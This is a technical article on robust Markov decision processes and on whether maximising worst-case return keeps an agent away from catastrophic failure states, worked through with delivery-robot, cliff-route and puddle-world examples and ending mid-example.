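# Worst-case return in robust Markov decision processes and the avoidance of catastrophe

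## Robust decision processes, worst-case return and irreversible failure

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly, where each action has a partly random result. People use it to plan inventories, medical treatments and the routes of robots. The ordinary version assumes that the agent knows the probabilities of those results. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent instead has a set of candidate probabilities, and it picks the way of acting whose worst average result across those candidates is best.

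Maximizing worst-case return in a robust Markov decision process can help an agent avoid catastrophe, but it doesn't guarantee this. The worst-case return is an average over outcomes under the least favorable model, and it can be high even when the agent runs a real risk of irreversible failure.

### States, actions and return

A decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a reward for each step. It also has transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in each possible next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

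Suppose a delivery robot is always in one of three states: ready, delayed or wrecked. When ready, it can make its next delivery through a corridor or down an outdoor ramp. The corridor earns 3 and always leaves the robot ready. The ramp is quicker and earns 4, but it is sometimes icy. By the operator's best estimate, the ramp leaves the robot ready with probability 0.90, delayed with probability 0.08 and wrecked with probability 0.02. A delayed robot earns nothing for one step while somebody puts it back on its wheels, and is then ready again. A wrecked robot earns nothing and stays wrecked.

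A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns one fixed action to each state ("when ready, take the corridor"). More elaborate policies may involve randomness or depend on what happened earlier.

To compare policies we need a single number for each. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes from November 2026 that gives the current theory in one place, uses the discounted return:

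$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $P$ the transition probabilities, $r$ the reward at each step, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of a reward with each further step into the future. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. $1-\gamma$ can also be read as the probability, at each step, that the process ends and gives no further reward.

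With $\gamma=0.9$ the corridor is worth $3+2.7+2.43+\dots=30$. The ramp takes a line of algebra. If $v$ is the value of being ready and always using the ramp, then a delayed robot is worth $0.9v$, a wrecked one is worth 0, and

$$v=4+0.9\,(0.90\,v+0.08\times0.9\,v),$$

which gives $v\approx31.9$. So on the best estimate the robot should take the ramp.

### A maximum over policies of a minimum over models

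The 0.02 was probably estimated from a short log of winter deliveries, so it may be inaccurate. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) starts from the concern that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which are often poorly estimated in practice.

Suppose the log is consistent with any probabilities in these ranges, so long as they add up to 1:

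| After a trip down the ramp | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Delayed | 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Wrecked | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.05 |

The middle column gives the nominal model, the single best estimate. The last column describes the ambiguity set, the set of all transition models that the agent treats as possible. Many papers, including Grand-Clément's notes, call it an uncertainty set. The ambiguity set here uses intervals, but other kinds include a ball of some radius around the nominal model and the contamination set, in which any state may replace the next one with a fixed small probability.

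Write $\mathcal{P}$ for the ambiguity set. The robust problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P).$$

The inner part, $\min_{P}R(\pi,P)$, is the worst-case return of the policy $\pi$, the lowest expected return it gets under any model in the set. A robust policy is one that maximizes this worst-case return. People often picture the problem as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an imaginary opponent, usually called Nature, then picks the model that gives that policy its lowest expected return.

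In the robot's worst model, the ramp leaves it ready with probability 0.80, delayed with probability 0.15 and wrecked with probability 0.05. The ramp is then worth about 25.2, a fifth less than estimated. The corridor is still worth 30, since nothing about it is in doubt. The robust policy therefore takes the corridor, and as a by-product the robot never gets wrecked.

The idea goes back at least to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Those early models kept the probabilities inside a fixed region. In *Robust dynamic programming* (technical report 2002, journal article 2005), Iyengar complained that nobody had discussed how to construct that region. Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui proposed building it from standard statistical confidence regions. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (preprint 2010, journal version 2013), Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem likewise start from an observed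 history, derive a region that contains the true parameters with probability $1-\beta$, and look for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region.

If the uncertainty set contains the true model with probability 95%, then with at least that probability the robust policy's true expected return is no lower than the computed worst case. This guarantee applies only to the expected return, so the return from a single run of the robot can be well below the computed worst case.

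### The robust Bellman equation

Nobody solves the problem by listing every policy and every model. The standard method works backwards from the value of the next state. If $v(s)$ is the best worst-case return from state $s$, then

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big),$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ is the set of plausible next-state probabilities for action $a$ in state $s$. This is the robust Bellman equation. Without the minimum it is the ordinary Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who worked on such problems in the 1950s.

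Robust value iteration starts with a guess for each state's value, puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the equation, takes the results as the next guesses, and repeats. For the robot, the first guesses are 20 for ready, 18 for delayed and 0 for wrecked.

The corridor gives $3+0.9\times20=21$. For the ramp we first need the least favourable probabilities. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey that joins the AI literature to the one on formal verification, describe a quick way to find them when the set consists of intervals:

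1. Give every next state its lowest allowed probability. Here that uses up $0.80+0.05+0.01=0.86$ and leaves 0.14 to hand out.
2. Sort the next states by current value, worst first: wrecked, delayed, ready.
3. Raise each in turn to its upper limit until nothing is left. Wrecked goes up to 0.05 and takes 0.04. Delayed goes up to 0.15 and takes the other 0.10. Ready stays at 0.80.

The ramp's value is then $4+0.9\,(0.80\times20+0.15\times18+0.05\times0)=20.83$, which is less than 21. With the nominal probabilities, it would have been 21.50, and the ramp would have been the better choice. The value of ready becomes 21, the value of delayed becomes $0.9\times20=18$, and the value of wrecked stays at 0.

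Repeating this sweep leads to the true values of 30, 27 and 0. Each sweep multiplies the largest error in the table by at most $\gamma$. In the sweep above, that error fell from 10 to 9.

If the table starts at zero instead, the ramp has the higher value in the first five sweeps, and the corridor has the higher value from the sixth on. This happens because the $n$-th sweep from zero solves the problem of an agent with only $n$ steps left. A wreck lowers the return only through the future income the robot loses, and with five steps or fewer to go, that loss is so small that the extra unit of pay outweighs it, even under the worst model.

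### Rectangularity

The procedure above implicitly assumes that the least favourable probabilities for the ramp can be chosen independently of the rest of the model. This property is called rectangularity, and it has a stronger and a weaker form.

An ambiguity set is state-action-wise rectangular (sa-rectangular in most papers) if it is a Cartesian product $\times_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{sa}$, so any combination of allowed transition distributions for the separate state-action pairs is an allowed model. It is state-wise rectangular (s-rectangular) if it is a product $\times_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s}$ over states only, so the distributions for different actions in one state may depend on each other, but those in different states may not.

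The robot's set has the stronger property because only the ramp's chance of a wreck is unknown. If there is also ice outside the corridor door, and the corridor's unknown chance of a wreck is always half the ramp's, then choosing one chance fixes the other and the set loses the stronger property. It is still state-wise rectangular, because both routes start from the ready state. If a delayed robot also has to cross the same ice on its way back, with the same unknown chance of a wreck, then that chance applies in two states and the set has neither property.

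Rectangularity decides how hard the problem is and what kind of policy solves it. For convex sets (those that contain every mixture of their members), with the model unknown but fixed, Suilen and colleagues summarise the results of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem as follows:

| Convex ambiguity set | Kind of policy that suffices | Computing a fixed policy's worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| State-action-wise rectangular | Depends on the current state, no coin tosses | Polynomial time |
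| State-wise rectangular | Depends on the current state, may need coin tosses | Polynomial time |
| Not rectangular | May need coin tosses and memory of the whole history | NP-hard |

An agent can sometimes improve its worst-case return by choosing actions at random. A small example from Grand-Clément amounts to a hall with two doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1, the other to a room that gives 0, and both rooms lead back to the hall. The agent does not know which door is which. If it always takes the same door, its worst-case return is 0. If it tosses a coin each time, its return is about 2.37 (at $\gamma=0.9$) whichever door is the good one, so its worst-case return is also about 2.37.

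The agent can do better still by trying a door once, remembering the result and acting on it from then on, which gives a return of about 4.29. This works because there are only two candidate models and one trial tells them apart, but it also requires that the agent can leave the bad room. Memory stops helping if the set is expanded so that one door leads to the good room with any probability p between 0 and 1, and the other with probability 1 − p. The set then includes a model in which each door leads to the good room with probability 1/2, and under that model no policy has a return above 2.37.

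The NP-hardness in the last row of the table means, roughly, that nobody knows or expects to find a method that stays fast on all large cases. It applies even to evaluating a fixed policy. Grand-Clément's proof, which adapts one by Joel Goh and coauthors, embeds in this evaluation the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a network of one-way streets has a round trip that visits every junction exactly once. Each junction becomes a state with a single action, and only the starting junction gives a reward, which is 1. The ambiguity set contains every assignment of probabilities to the streets in which the probabilities into each junction, as well as those out of it, add up to 1.

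The return is lowest in the model that keeps the traveller away from the start for as long as possible. With $n$ junctions, the average time to get back cannot exceed $n$ steps, so the return cannot fall below $1/(1-\gamma^{n})$. The worst-case return equals this bound exactly when the full round trip exists. A method that always computed the worst-case return quickly could therefore be used to solve the puzzle quickly. The rule about incoming probabilities makes the problem hard because it ties together the choices at different junctions.

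There isn't much room for an assumption that allows more realistic ambiguity sets and still keeps the robust Bellman equation valid. Grand-Clément proves that, for a closed ambiguity set, the equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is state-wise rectangular once all mixtures of its members are added. There are some exceptions for special reward structures. Otherwise, people assume rectangularity because the method needs it, whether or not it matches the world. Iyengar already warned that the assumption "is not always appropriate", and one known drawback is excessive caution, since the bad values at every state can then all occur together.

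### Failure states and two kinds of uncertainty

A failure state is an absorbing state (one that no action can leave) that represents a catastrophe, as the wrecked state does. The goal can also be an absorbing state, so absorption alone does not make a state a failure state.

The failure probability of a policy under a model is the chance that the agent ever reaches a failure state. Its worst-case value is the highest such chance over the ambiguity set. For a rectangular set, this value can be computed with a modified robust Bellman equation that omits the rewards and discount factor, fixes the value of the failure state at 1, and takes the maximum over the set instead of the minimum. The chance of a wreck is zero for the corridor. After ten trips down the ramp, it is about 18% under the nominal model and about 40% under the worst one. If the robot keeps using the ramp forever, the chance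 is 100% under every model in the set, because each gives a risk of at least 1% per trip.

Return and failure probability measure different things, partly because return is discounted. At $\gamma=0.9$, a failure fifty steps from now that forfeits a future worth 30 at that point lowers today's return by only about 0.15. Failure probability is not discounted, so a failure counts the same whenever it happens.

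The lowest return and the highest failure probability may come from different models. The return is lowest when the spare probability goes to the states with the lowest value, and the failure probability is highest when it goes to the states from which failure is most likely. For the robot, "wrecked" is the first such state in both cases. If each delay carried a large enough penalty, "delayed" would have a lower value than "wrecked". With slightly less spare probability available, the model that minimises the return would then assign it to delays and leave the risk of a wreck near its minimum.

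The deeper reason for the gap is that the robust objective treats two kinds of uncertainty differently. The first is uncertainty about the model, such as whether the risk of a wreck on the ramp is 1% or 5%. The second is chance within a known model, such as whether a particular trip ends in a wreck when the risk is exactly 5%. Iyengar follows the decision theorists in calling the first "ambiguity" and keeping "uncertainty" for the second, while other writers call them epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. The robust objective takes a minimum over the first kind and an expectation over the second, so its pessimism applies only to the choice of model. Within the worst model, the agent is risk-neutral.

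If the reward for the ramp increases from 4 to 6 and nothing else changes, the ramp's worst-case return rises to about 37.9, above the corridor's 30, and the robust policy sends the robot down the ramp at every opportunity. The policy switches to the ramp at a reward of roughly 4.76. Under the worst model, every run eventually ends in a wreck, and one in twenty ends on the first trip, with a total return of 6.

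More data would not help. If the operator learned that the risk was exactly 5%, the ambiguity set would shrink to a single model. The worst-case return would then equal the expected return under that model, so the robust policy would simply maximise expected return and would still choose the ramp.

With the same ice and the same ambiguity set, the robust policy keeps the robot safe forever when the reward is 4 but is certain to destroy it when the reward is 6. When does the policy with the highest worst-case return also have a low failure probability?

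## A cliff route in numbers: what a minimum return says about the chance of disaster

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a headland once. The cliff route gives a reward of 100. The inland route is slower and gives 40, but has no risk of a fall. A fall from the cliff destroys the robot and subtracts $C$ from the total reward. The ambiguity set allows any fall probability up to 5%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the robot receives the 100 even if it falls.

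The cliff route's worst-case return is then $100-0.05\,C$, and the inland route's is 40. At $C=1{,}000$ the cliff route's worst-case return is 50, so the robust policy takes it, even though the chance of a fall may be as high as 5% and the inland route has no risk of a fall. The robust policy takes the inland route only when $C$ exceeds 1,200.

That threshold is the extra reward divided by the extra risk, $60/0.05$. At $C=1{,}000$, each percentage point of fall probability lowers the robot's expected return by 10, while the cliff route adds 12 in reward per point. The calculation treats the fall as a loss like any other and doesn't mark it as irreversible, so the robot accepts the risk if the extra reward is large enough.

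Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object to handling disasters with a large penalty. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode, where the return represents the plant's yield. Combining the cost of an explosion with the yield seems inappropriate to them when lives are at stake. They also note that the designer still doesn't know how probable the disaster is. I think this second objection is only partly right, because the penalty and the worst-case return together limit that probability.

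### Two bounds

Write the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under a model $P$ as

$$R(\pi,P)=T(\pi,P)-C\,F(\pi,P),$$

where $T$ is the expected return from the task itself, always between 0 and some maximum $G$, and $F$ is the failure probability. Let $W(\pi)$ be the worst-case return and $\bar F(\pi)$ the worst-case failure probability.

No model in the set gives a return below $W(\pi)$, and no task return exceeds $G$. So for every model in the set,

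$$W(\pi)\;\le\;T(\pi,P)-C\,F(\pi,P)\;\le\;G-C\,F(\pi,P).$$

Rearranging gives $F(\pi,P)\le(G-W(\pi))/C$. Since this is true of every model, it is true of the one in which failure is most likely:

$$\bar F(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{G-W(\pi)}{C}.$$

We can call this limit the failure bound. With $G=100$ and $C=1{,}000$, the cliff route's worst-case return of 50 gives a bound of $50/1{,}000=5\%$, which is exactly the real chance of disaster. The inland route's worst-case return of 40 gives 6%, although its real chance is zero. So the bound is lower for the more dangerous route. A low worst-case return can come from danger or from low rewards, and you can't tell which from the number alone. For example, a worst-case return of 40 fits both the inland route and a cliff route with a 6% chance of a fall.

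The worst-case return also gives a lower bound on the worst-case failure probability. In the model that gives the lowest return, the task still earns at least 0, so $W(\pi)\ge-C\,\bar F(\pi)$, and therefore $\bar F(\pi)\ge-W(\pi)/C$. Together, the upper and lower bounds confine $\bar F(\pi)$ to an interval of width $G/C$. If the loss $C$ is large compared with $G$, the most the task can earn, this interval is narrow, and ranking policies by worst-case return is nearly the same as ranking them by worst-case failure probability.

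To make "nearly" exact, let $f$ be the lowest worst-case failure probability that any policy can reach, and take a policy that reaches it. Its worst-case return is at least $-C f$. The robust policy's worst-case return is at least as high, by definition. Putting $-Cf$ in place of $W$ in the failure bound gives, for the robust policy $\pi^*$,

$$\bar F(\pi^*)\;\le\;f+\frac{G}{C}.$$

We call this the excess bound because it limits the avoidable danger under the robust policy. In the example, $f=0$ and $G/C$ is 10%, so the actual excess of 5% is within the limit.

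To keep the excess at or below 1%, the excess bound requires a penalty $C$ of at least 100 times $G$, or 10,000 here. With that penalty, the robot refuses this cliff route, but it would still take one with a worst-case fall probability of 0.5% for the same extra reward.

With a finite choice of routes, the excess drops to zero when $C$ is large enough. If the second-safest route is 5 percentage points worse than the safest, the robust policy must take the safest one when $G/C$ is below 5%, which happens once $C$ exceeds 2,000. The actual switch comes at 1,200 because the proof uses zero for the safest policy's task return, while the inland route earns 40. Replacing $G$ by $100-40$ gives exactly 1,200. In a real problem, finding the gap between the safest policy and the next requires calculating failure probabilities, and there is little need for the bound once those are known.

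Neither proof uses rectangularity. It matters only because computing $W$ is usually intractable without it.

### What has to be true for the bounds to hold

The bounds are guaranteed only if the ambiguity set contains the true model. If erosion has raised the real fall probability to 20%, the cliff route has a value of $-100$ at $C=1{,}000$, and the 5% limit is false. If the set contains the true model with 95% confidence, the bounds also hold with 95% confidence. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, doubt that agents will often have such a set. Robust methods need roughly correct transition probabilities everywhere, and an agent that learns them by observation has to observe the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

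The designer must also have included the loss in the reward. Suppose the cliff route paid 100 on safe arrival and a fall only forfeited that payment. The worst-case return would be 95 for the cliff and 40 for the alternative, so the robust policy would take the cliff. If the forfeited payment is treated as a loss of $C=G$, the excess bound is 100%, so it doesn't limit the excess.

In a discounted problem, $F$ is a discounted failure probability. A loss $n$ steps from now enters the return as $\gamma^n C$, so a failure at that time counts as only $\gamma^n$ of a failure. This is sensible if the process really may end at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, because $F is then the probability of failing before the end. But $F$ is misleading if the discount factor is there only for convenience. Geibel and Wysotzki, who use a discounted risk in one version of their method, note that it never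 exceeds the true risk.

If every failure happens within $n$ steps, the true failure probability is at most $1/\gamma^n$ times the discounted one. This is what becomes of the cliff route's 5% limit when the fall comes later:

| Steps before the fall | Limit at $\gamma=0.9$ | Limit at $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 14% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 41% | 6.1% |
| 29 | none | 6.7% |
| 100 | none | 14% |
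| 299 | none | none |

A third route pays 100 at the start and ends in a certain fall 29 steps later. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $C=1{,}000$, the fall lowers the return by only 47, to 53. The robust policy therefore selects this certain fall over the ordinary cliff route (50) and the inland route (40).

Raising the discount factor brings the discounted failure probability closer to the real one, but in long tasks it also requires a larger penalty. If the robot can earn up to 100 at every step, then $G$ is $100/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1,000 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$. The penalty must therefore be ten times as large at $\gamma=0.99$ to give the same excess bound. Even a penalty much larger than any single reward may be small compared with the total discounted reward the robot can earn over a long task.

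Computing the failure probability separately from the return, as Geibel and Wysotzki do, avoids the discount. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) formulate the robust problem in two ways, one with the expected return and one with the probability of meeting a goal, which can be to avoid failure.

The excess bound may be useless even when all the conditions hold. Suppose a storm has damaged both routes, reports are scarce, and the safest route has a worst-case fall probability of 92%. At $C=1{,}000$ the bound is 102%. At $C=100{,}000$ it is 92.1%, so the robust policy's worst-case fall probability is close to the lowest possible, but the robot may still be very likely to fall.

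The bound also compares the routes' worst cases, not their actual risks. One route might have a true fall probability of 1% and a worst case of 93%, and the other a true probability of 60% and a worst case of 92%. If the penalty for falling is large enough, the robust policy takes the route with the 60% chance of a fall. Some ambiguity sets create this mismatch between worst-case and actual risk for every policy by construction.

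### The worst average and the worst outcome

"Worst case" also has an older, stricter meaning in this field. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, called it treacherous to decide by expected values and proposed a minimax criterion, under which the agent picks the policy whose worst possible outcome is best. This minimum is over possible outcomes, not over models.

Suppose the best estimate of the fall probability is 1%. The three ways of scoring the cliff route then give very different answers:

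| Score | Cliff route at $C=1{,}000$ | Inland route preferred once $C$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return on the best estimate | 90 | 6,000 |
| Worst-case return | 50 | 1,200 |
| Worst possible outcome | −900 | 60 |

The threshold in the last row does not depend on the probability of a fall. If that probability were at most one in a million, the threshold for worst-case return would rise to 60 million, but the threshold for the worst outcome would still be 60.

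*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example from Heger in which two policies have almost equal expected returns. The first has an expected return of $311+2\gamma$ and a worst-case return of $44+2\gamma$. The second always returns $310+2\gamma$. Maximising expected return means choosing the first policy, which gains 1 on average over the second but can return 266 less. Heger prefers the second policy, which seems the better choice here.

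Heger also gave a learning algorithm, Q̂-learning, that needs no probabilities. The agent keeps a table with a value for each action in each state. After every step, it compares the table's value for the action it just took with the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and keeps the lower of the two. Values therefore never rise, so one bad experience lowers an action's value permanently, however many good ones follow.

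If an ambiguity set lets any possible next state have probability 1, Nature always picks the worst one, and the worst-case return becomes the worst possible outcome, as in Heger's criterion. So enlarging an ambiguity set can move a robust policy closer to the policy that is optimal under Heger's criterion.

In 2003 Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in a simulated cliff world with random slips. According to García and Fernández, the agent showed extreme pessimism that could do more harm than good, and Cohen and Hutter summarise the result similarly. The agent apparently never reached its goal, probably because a slip could turn almost any route into a fall, so an agent that judged routes by their worst case had little reason to go anywhere.

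Geibel and Wysotzki tested policies on a grid of 36 squares with failure squares along two edges and two goals, one of them next to failure squares. Each move goes astray with probability 0.21. Under any policy, a long enough run of stray moves can take the robot into a failure square, so all policies have the same worst outcome and worst-case return cannot distinguish between them, even though their failure probabilities differ. The policy with the highest expected return had an average value of 0.46, but from two squares its failure probability was above the chosen limit of 13%. The safest policy stayed under 13% everywhere, and its average value was 0.442, only about 4% lower.

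Judging routes by their worst outcome can also make the agent reckless. If the inland route has a one in a million chance of a fall, its worst outcome at $C=1{,}000$ is $-960$, against $-900$ for the cliff route, so the agent takes the cliff. It would do so at any value of $C$. The inland route's worst-case return only drops from 40 to 39.999, and the robust policy still switches to that route at about $C=1{,}200$.

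Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call the worst-outcome criterion typically too restrictive. Heger's proposal, one of several attempts to soften it, ignores bad outcomes whose probability is below some $\alpha$. This excludes the one-in-a-million fall, but with $\alpha$ at 10% it also excludes the 5% fall, and then no value of $C$ would keep the robot off the cliff route.

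Gaskett's compromise was to value the next state as

$$(1-\beta)\max_a Q(s',a)+\beta\min_a Q(s',a),$$

where $Q(s',a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in the next state $s'$. This mixes the agent's best next action with its worst one. At $\beta=0.5$ the agent was about as pessimistic as with Q̂-learning, García and Fernández report, but it did reach the goal in some cases. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, later gave the same formula a natural reading. They treat the weight on the worst action as the probability that an attacker takes control in the next state. The agent then prepares for a rare event in proportion to its probability, which brings the average back in.

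### The case for worst-case return

Most people would instead trust the best estimate and maximise expected return, which can go badly wrong. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove a theorem about ambiguity sets with two models, the nominal one and one other. For discount factors close enough to 1, there is a decision process in which the optimal policy for the nominal model has a worst-case return at least $c/(1-\gamma)$ below that of the robust policy, where $c$ is a positive constant. With rewards between 0 and 1, the returns of any two policies differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so in order of magnitude, the policy optimised for the nominal model does as badly in its worst case as an arbitrary policy.

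A fork in a path is enough to produce such a gap. The left branch leads to a state with reward 1 at every step forever under the nominal model, and to a state with reward 0 forever under the other model. The right branch leads to a reward of 0.9 per step under both. The nominal policy goes left to gain an extra 0.1 per step, and its worst-case return is 0. The robust policy goes right, and its worst-case return is about 89 out of a possible 100 at $\gamma=0.99$.

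The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also concerns return, so it doesn't by itself prove anything about disasters. A similar argument applies to failure probability, and I find it more persuasive. Suppose ten robots have taken the cliff route and none has fallen. The best estimate of the fall probability is 0, so an agent that trusts the estimate takes the cliff route however large $C$ is. But at 95% confidence, ten safe crossings are also consistent with a fall probability of 26%. An agent whose ambiguity set includes probabilities up to 26% takes the inland route once $C$ exceeds about 230. A penalty has no effect when the model assigns the failure zero probability, so the nominal policy has no counterpart to the excess bound.

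Panaganti and Kalathil also tested an ordinary policy and a robust policy on two standard toy problems. In one, a gambler bets on coin flips until the money reaches 100 dollars or runs out. They computed both policies for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, then tested them with coins that land heads less often. In the other, an agent crosses a frozen lake with weak tiles. They computed the policies assuming that a step goes in the intended direction with probability 0.4, then tested them with a probability of 0.2 and some random actions added. They ran 1,000 trials per setting. The ordinary policy's success rate fell sharply as the coin got worse, and the robust policy did consistently better in both problems.

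These tests suit the robust policy, though. Both problems give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else, so a high worst-case return is nearly the same as a high worst-case chance of success. Unlike the cliff route example, neither gives extra reward for going near the danger.

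## Danger missing from the data: the puddle world and the unvisited failure state

The bounds on the cliff route hold only if the ambiguity set contains the true chance of a fall. If an agent builds the set from its own records, those records may contain no falls, perhaps because earlier robots were lucky or because their operators kept them well away from the edge. Research on this kind of data has produced a robot that drives round a puddle it has no record of, and a proof that practice alone, however long, sometimes can't teach an agent the robust policy.

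### Planning around a gap in the records

*Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, extends a 2010 conference paper about planning from a fixed batch of records. Each record describes one move by a robot: its starting position, action, reward and resulting position. The world is deterministic, so the same action from the same position always has the same result. But positions are continuous, so the robot will hardly ever be exactly where a record begins.

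The robot also knows two numbers in advance, called Lipschitz constants. If two robots start a distance $d$ apart and take the same action, their rewards differ by at most $L_r d$, and they end up at most $L_f d$ apart. The ambiguity set contains every combination of dynamics and rewards that matches the records and satisfies these two limits. The aim is to find the sequence of actions whose lowest return across the set is as high as possible.

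This set is not rectangular, because the limits constrain neighbouring points jointly. Finding the exact minimum is a non-convex optimisation problem, so the algorithm, Cautious Generalization Reinforcement Learning (CGRL), uses a lower bound on that minimum.

To get the bound, CGRL stitches records together. For each planned action it picks a record of that action, and it adds up the recorded rewards. The records rarely join up. One ends at some point and the next begins a distance $d$ away, while the real robot would carry on from the first point. With $n$ actions to go, this jump can change the next reward by at most $L_r d$. By then the two positions may be $L_f d$ apart, so the reward after that can change by $L_r L_f d$, and so on. CGRL therefore subtracts $\Lambda_n d$, where

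$$\Lambda_n=L_r\,(1+L_f+L_f^2+\dots+L_f^{\,n-1}).$$

For a plan of $H$ actions with recorded rewards $r_t$ and jumps $d_t$, the bound is

$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big(r_t-\Lambda_{H-t}\,d_t\big),$$

where $d_0$ is the distance from the robot's starting point to the first record. No environment in the set gives the plan a return below $B$. CGRL then looks for the chain of records with the highest $B$, which is a shortest-path problem. The computing time grows with the square of the number of records.

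Suppose the robot has three moves, $L_f=1$ and $L_r=10$ per metre. The recorded rewards on the straight route total 50, but no record begins in the middle of the field, so the chain has to jump 1 metre sideways before the second move. With two moves to go, this jump subtracts 20, which leaves a bound of 30. The recorded rewards on the route round the edge total 40, and its two jumps of 0.1 metres subtract 2 and 1, which leaves a bound of 37. CGRL therefore takes the longer route, although the records contain no evidence that the straight one is bad.

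### The puddle experiment

Fonteneau and colleagues tried this on a standard test problem, in which a puddle lies between the robot's starting point and an area of high reward. Driving through the puddle brings very negative rewards. One batch of records evenly covered all the ground the robot could reach. They made a second by deleting the records with very negative rewards.

They compared CGRL with fitted Q iteration, which works backwards from the last step and uses a regression (here an ensemble of randomised decision trees) to estimate values between the records. With the full batch, both methods' paths went round the puddle and earned similar rewards. When the puddle records were removed, CGRL's path still went round it, but fitted Q iteration's went straight through, because its regression estimated the missing values from the nearest records, which all came from dry ground.

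This example has only one robot and one puddle, and deleting the data from the puddle left a gap that matched the danger exactly. CGRL would have made the same detour around a harmless area with no data. Still, such gaps are realistic, since careful drivers leave few records of the places they avoid.

### How loose the bound is

Even with the full batch, the lower bound turned out to be "rather conservative". It can get much worse on longer journeys, because the multiplier on each jump grows exponentially with the number of remaining steps when $L_f$ is above 1. This is $\Lambda_n$ for $L_r=1$:

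| Steps to go | $L_f=0.9$ | $L_f=1$ | $L_f=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 20 | 187 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 50 | 45,497 |

With $L_r=10$ per metre and $L_f=1.2$, a jump of one centimetre at the start of a fifty-step journey lowers the bound by about 4,550.

The damage depends on the jumps, though. If the batch contains an unbroken run from the robot's starting point, that chain has no jumps and its bound equals its actual return, whatever the constants are. The robot therefore needs good data only along the route it takes. As records fill the space, the gap between bound and true return shrinks at least in proportion to the largest hole in the data. Once that hole is small enough, CGRL is certain to pick an optimal plan.

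A loose bound may also be enough to rule out a disaster. In a deterministic world, a plan's failure probability is either 0 or 1, so proving it is below 1 proves the plan is safe. Suppose the task can earn at most 50 and reaching the deepest part of the puddle carries a penalty of 1,000. A plan that goes there returns at most −950. If the penalty can build up over a single metre, $L_r$ has to be about 1,000, and the lower bound on the longer route's return drops from 37 to −260. That is too far below the actual return of about 40 to be a useful forecast, but it is above −950, so the route can't lead to the deepest part. The straight route's bound is −1,950, which is too low to rule that out.

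A cliff is harder for CGRL to handle than a puddle, because two robots one centimetre apart, on either side of the edge, can end up 100 metres apart. $L_f$ would therefore have to be at least 10,000. With a constant that large, almost any jump makes the bound useless, and CGRL can do nothing with confidence except repeat a recorded run.

### A worst case outside the training data

CGRL plans from data that someone else collected. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that collects its own data by acting in the nominal model, such as a simulator. The agent practises for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Its score is the worst-case return over a set of models around the nominal one, because the real world may differ from the simulator.

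The set uses total variation distance, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ over next states is

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|p(s')-q(s')|.$$

The total variation set of radius $\rho$ contains, for each state and action, every distribution within distance $\rho$ of the nominal one. Nature can therefore move up to $\rho$ of the probability between next states, and it minimises the return by moving probability from the best to the worst. If taking the ramp leaves the delivery robot ready, delayed or wrecked with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, then at $\rho=0.05$ the worst-case probabilities are 0.85, 0.08 and 0.07.

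Lu and colleagues also let Nature assign positive probability to states that the nominal model never reaches from the current state. They call the resulting difficulty the curse of support shift, where the support is the set of states with positive probability.

The hard case has two states, good and bad. An episode has three steps and starts in the good state. Each step earns 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. In the nominal model the agent never leaves the good state. If it were in the bad state at the second step, one action would return it to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with a lower probability $q$. The problem has two versions, which differ only in which action is better.

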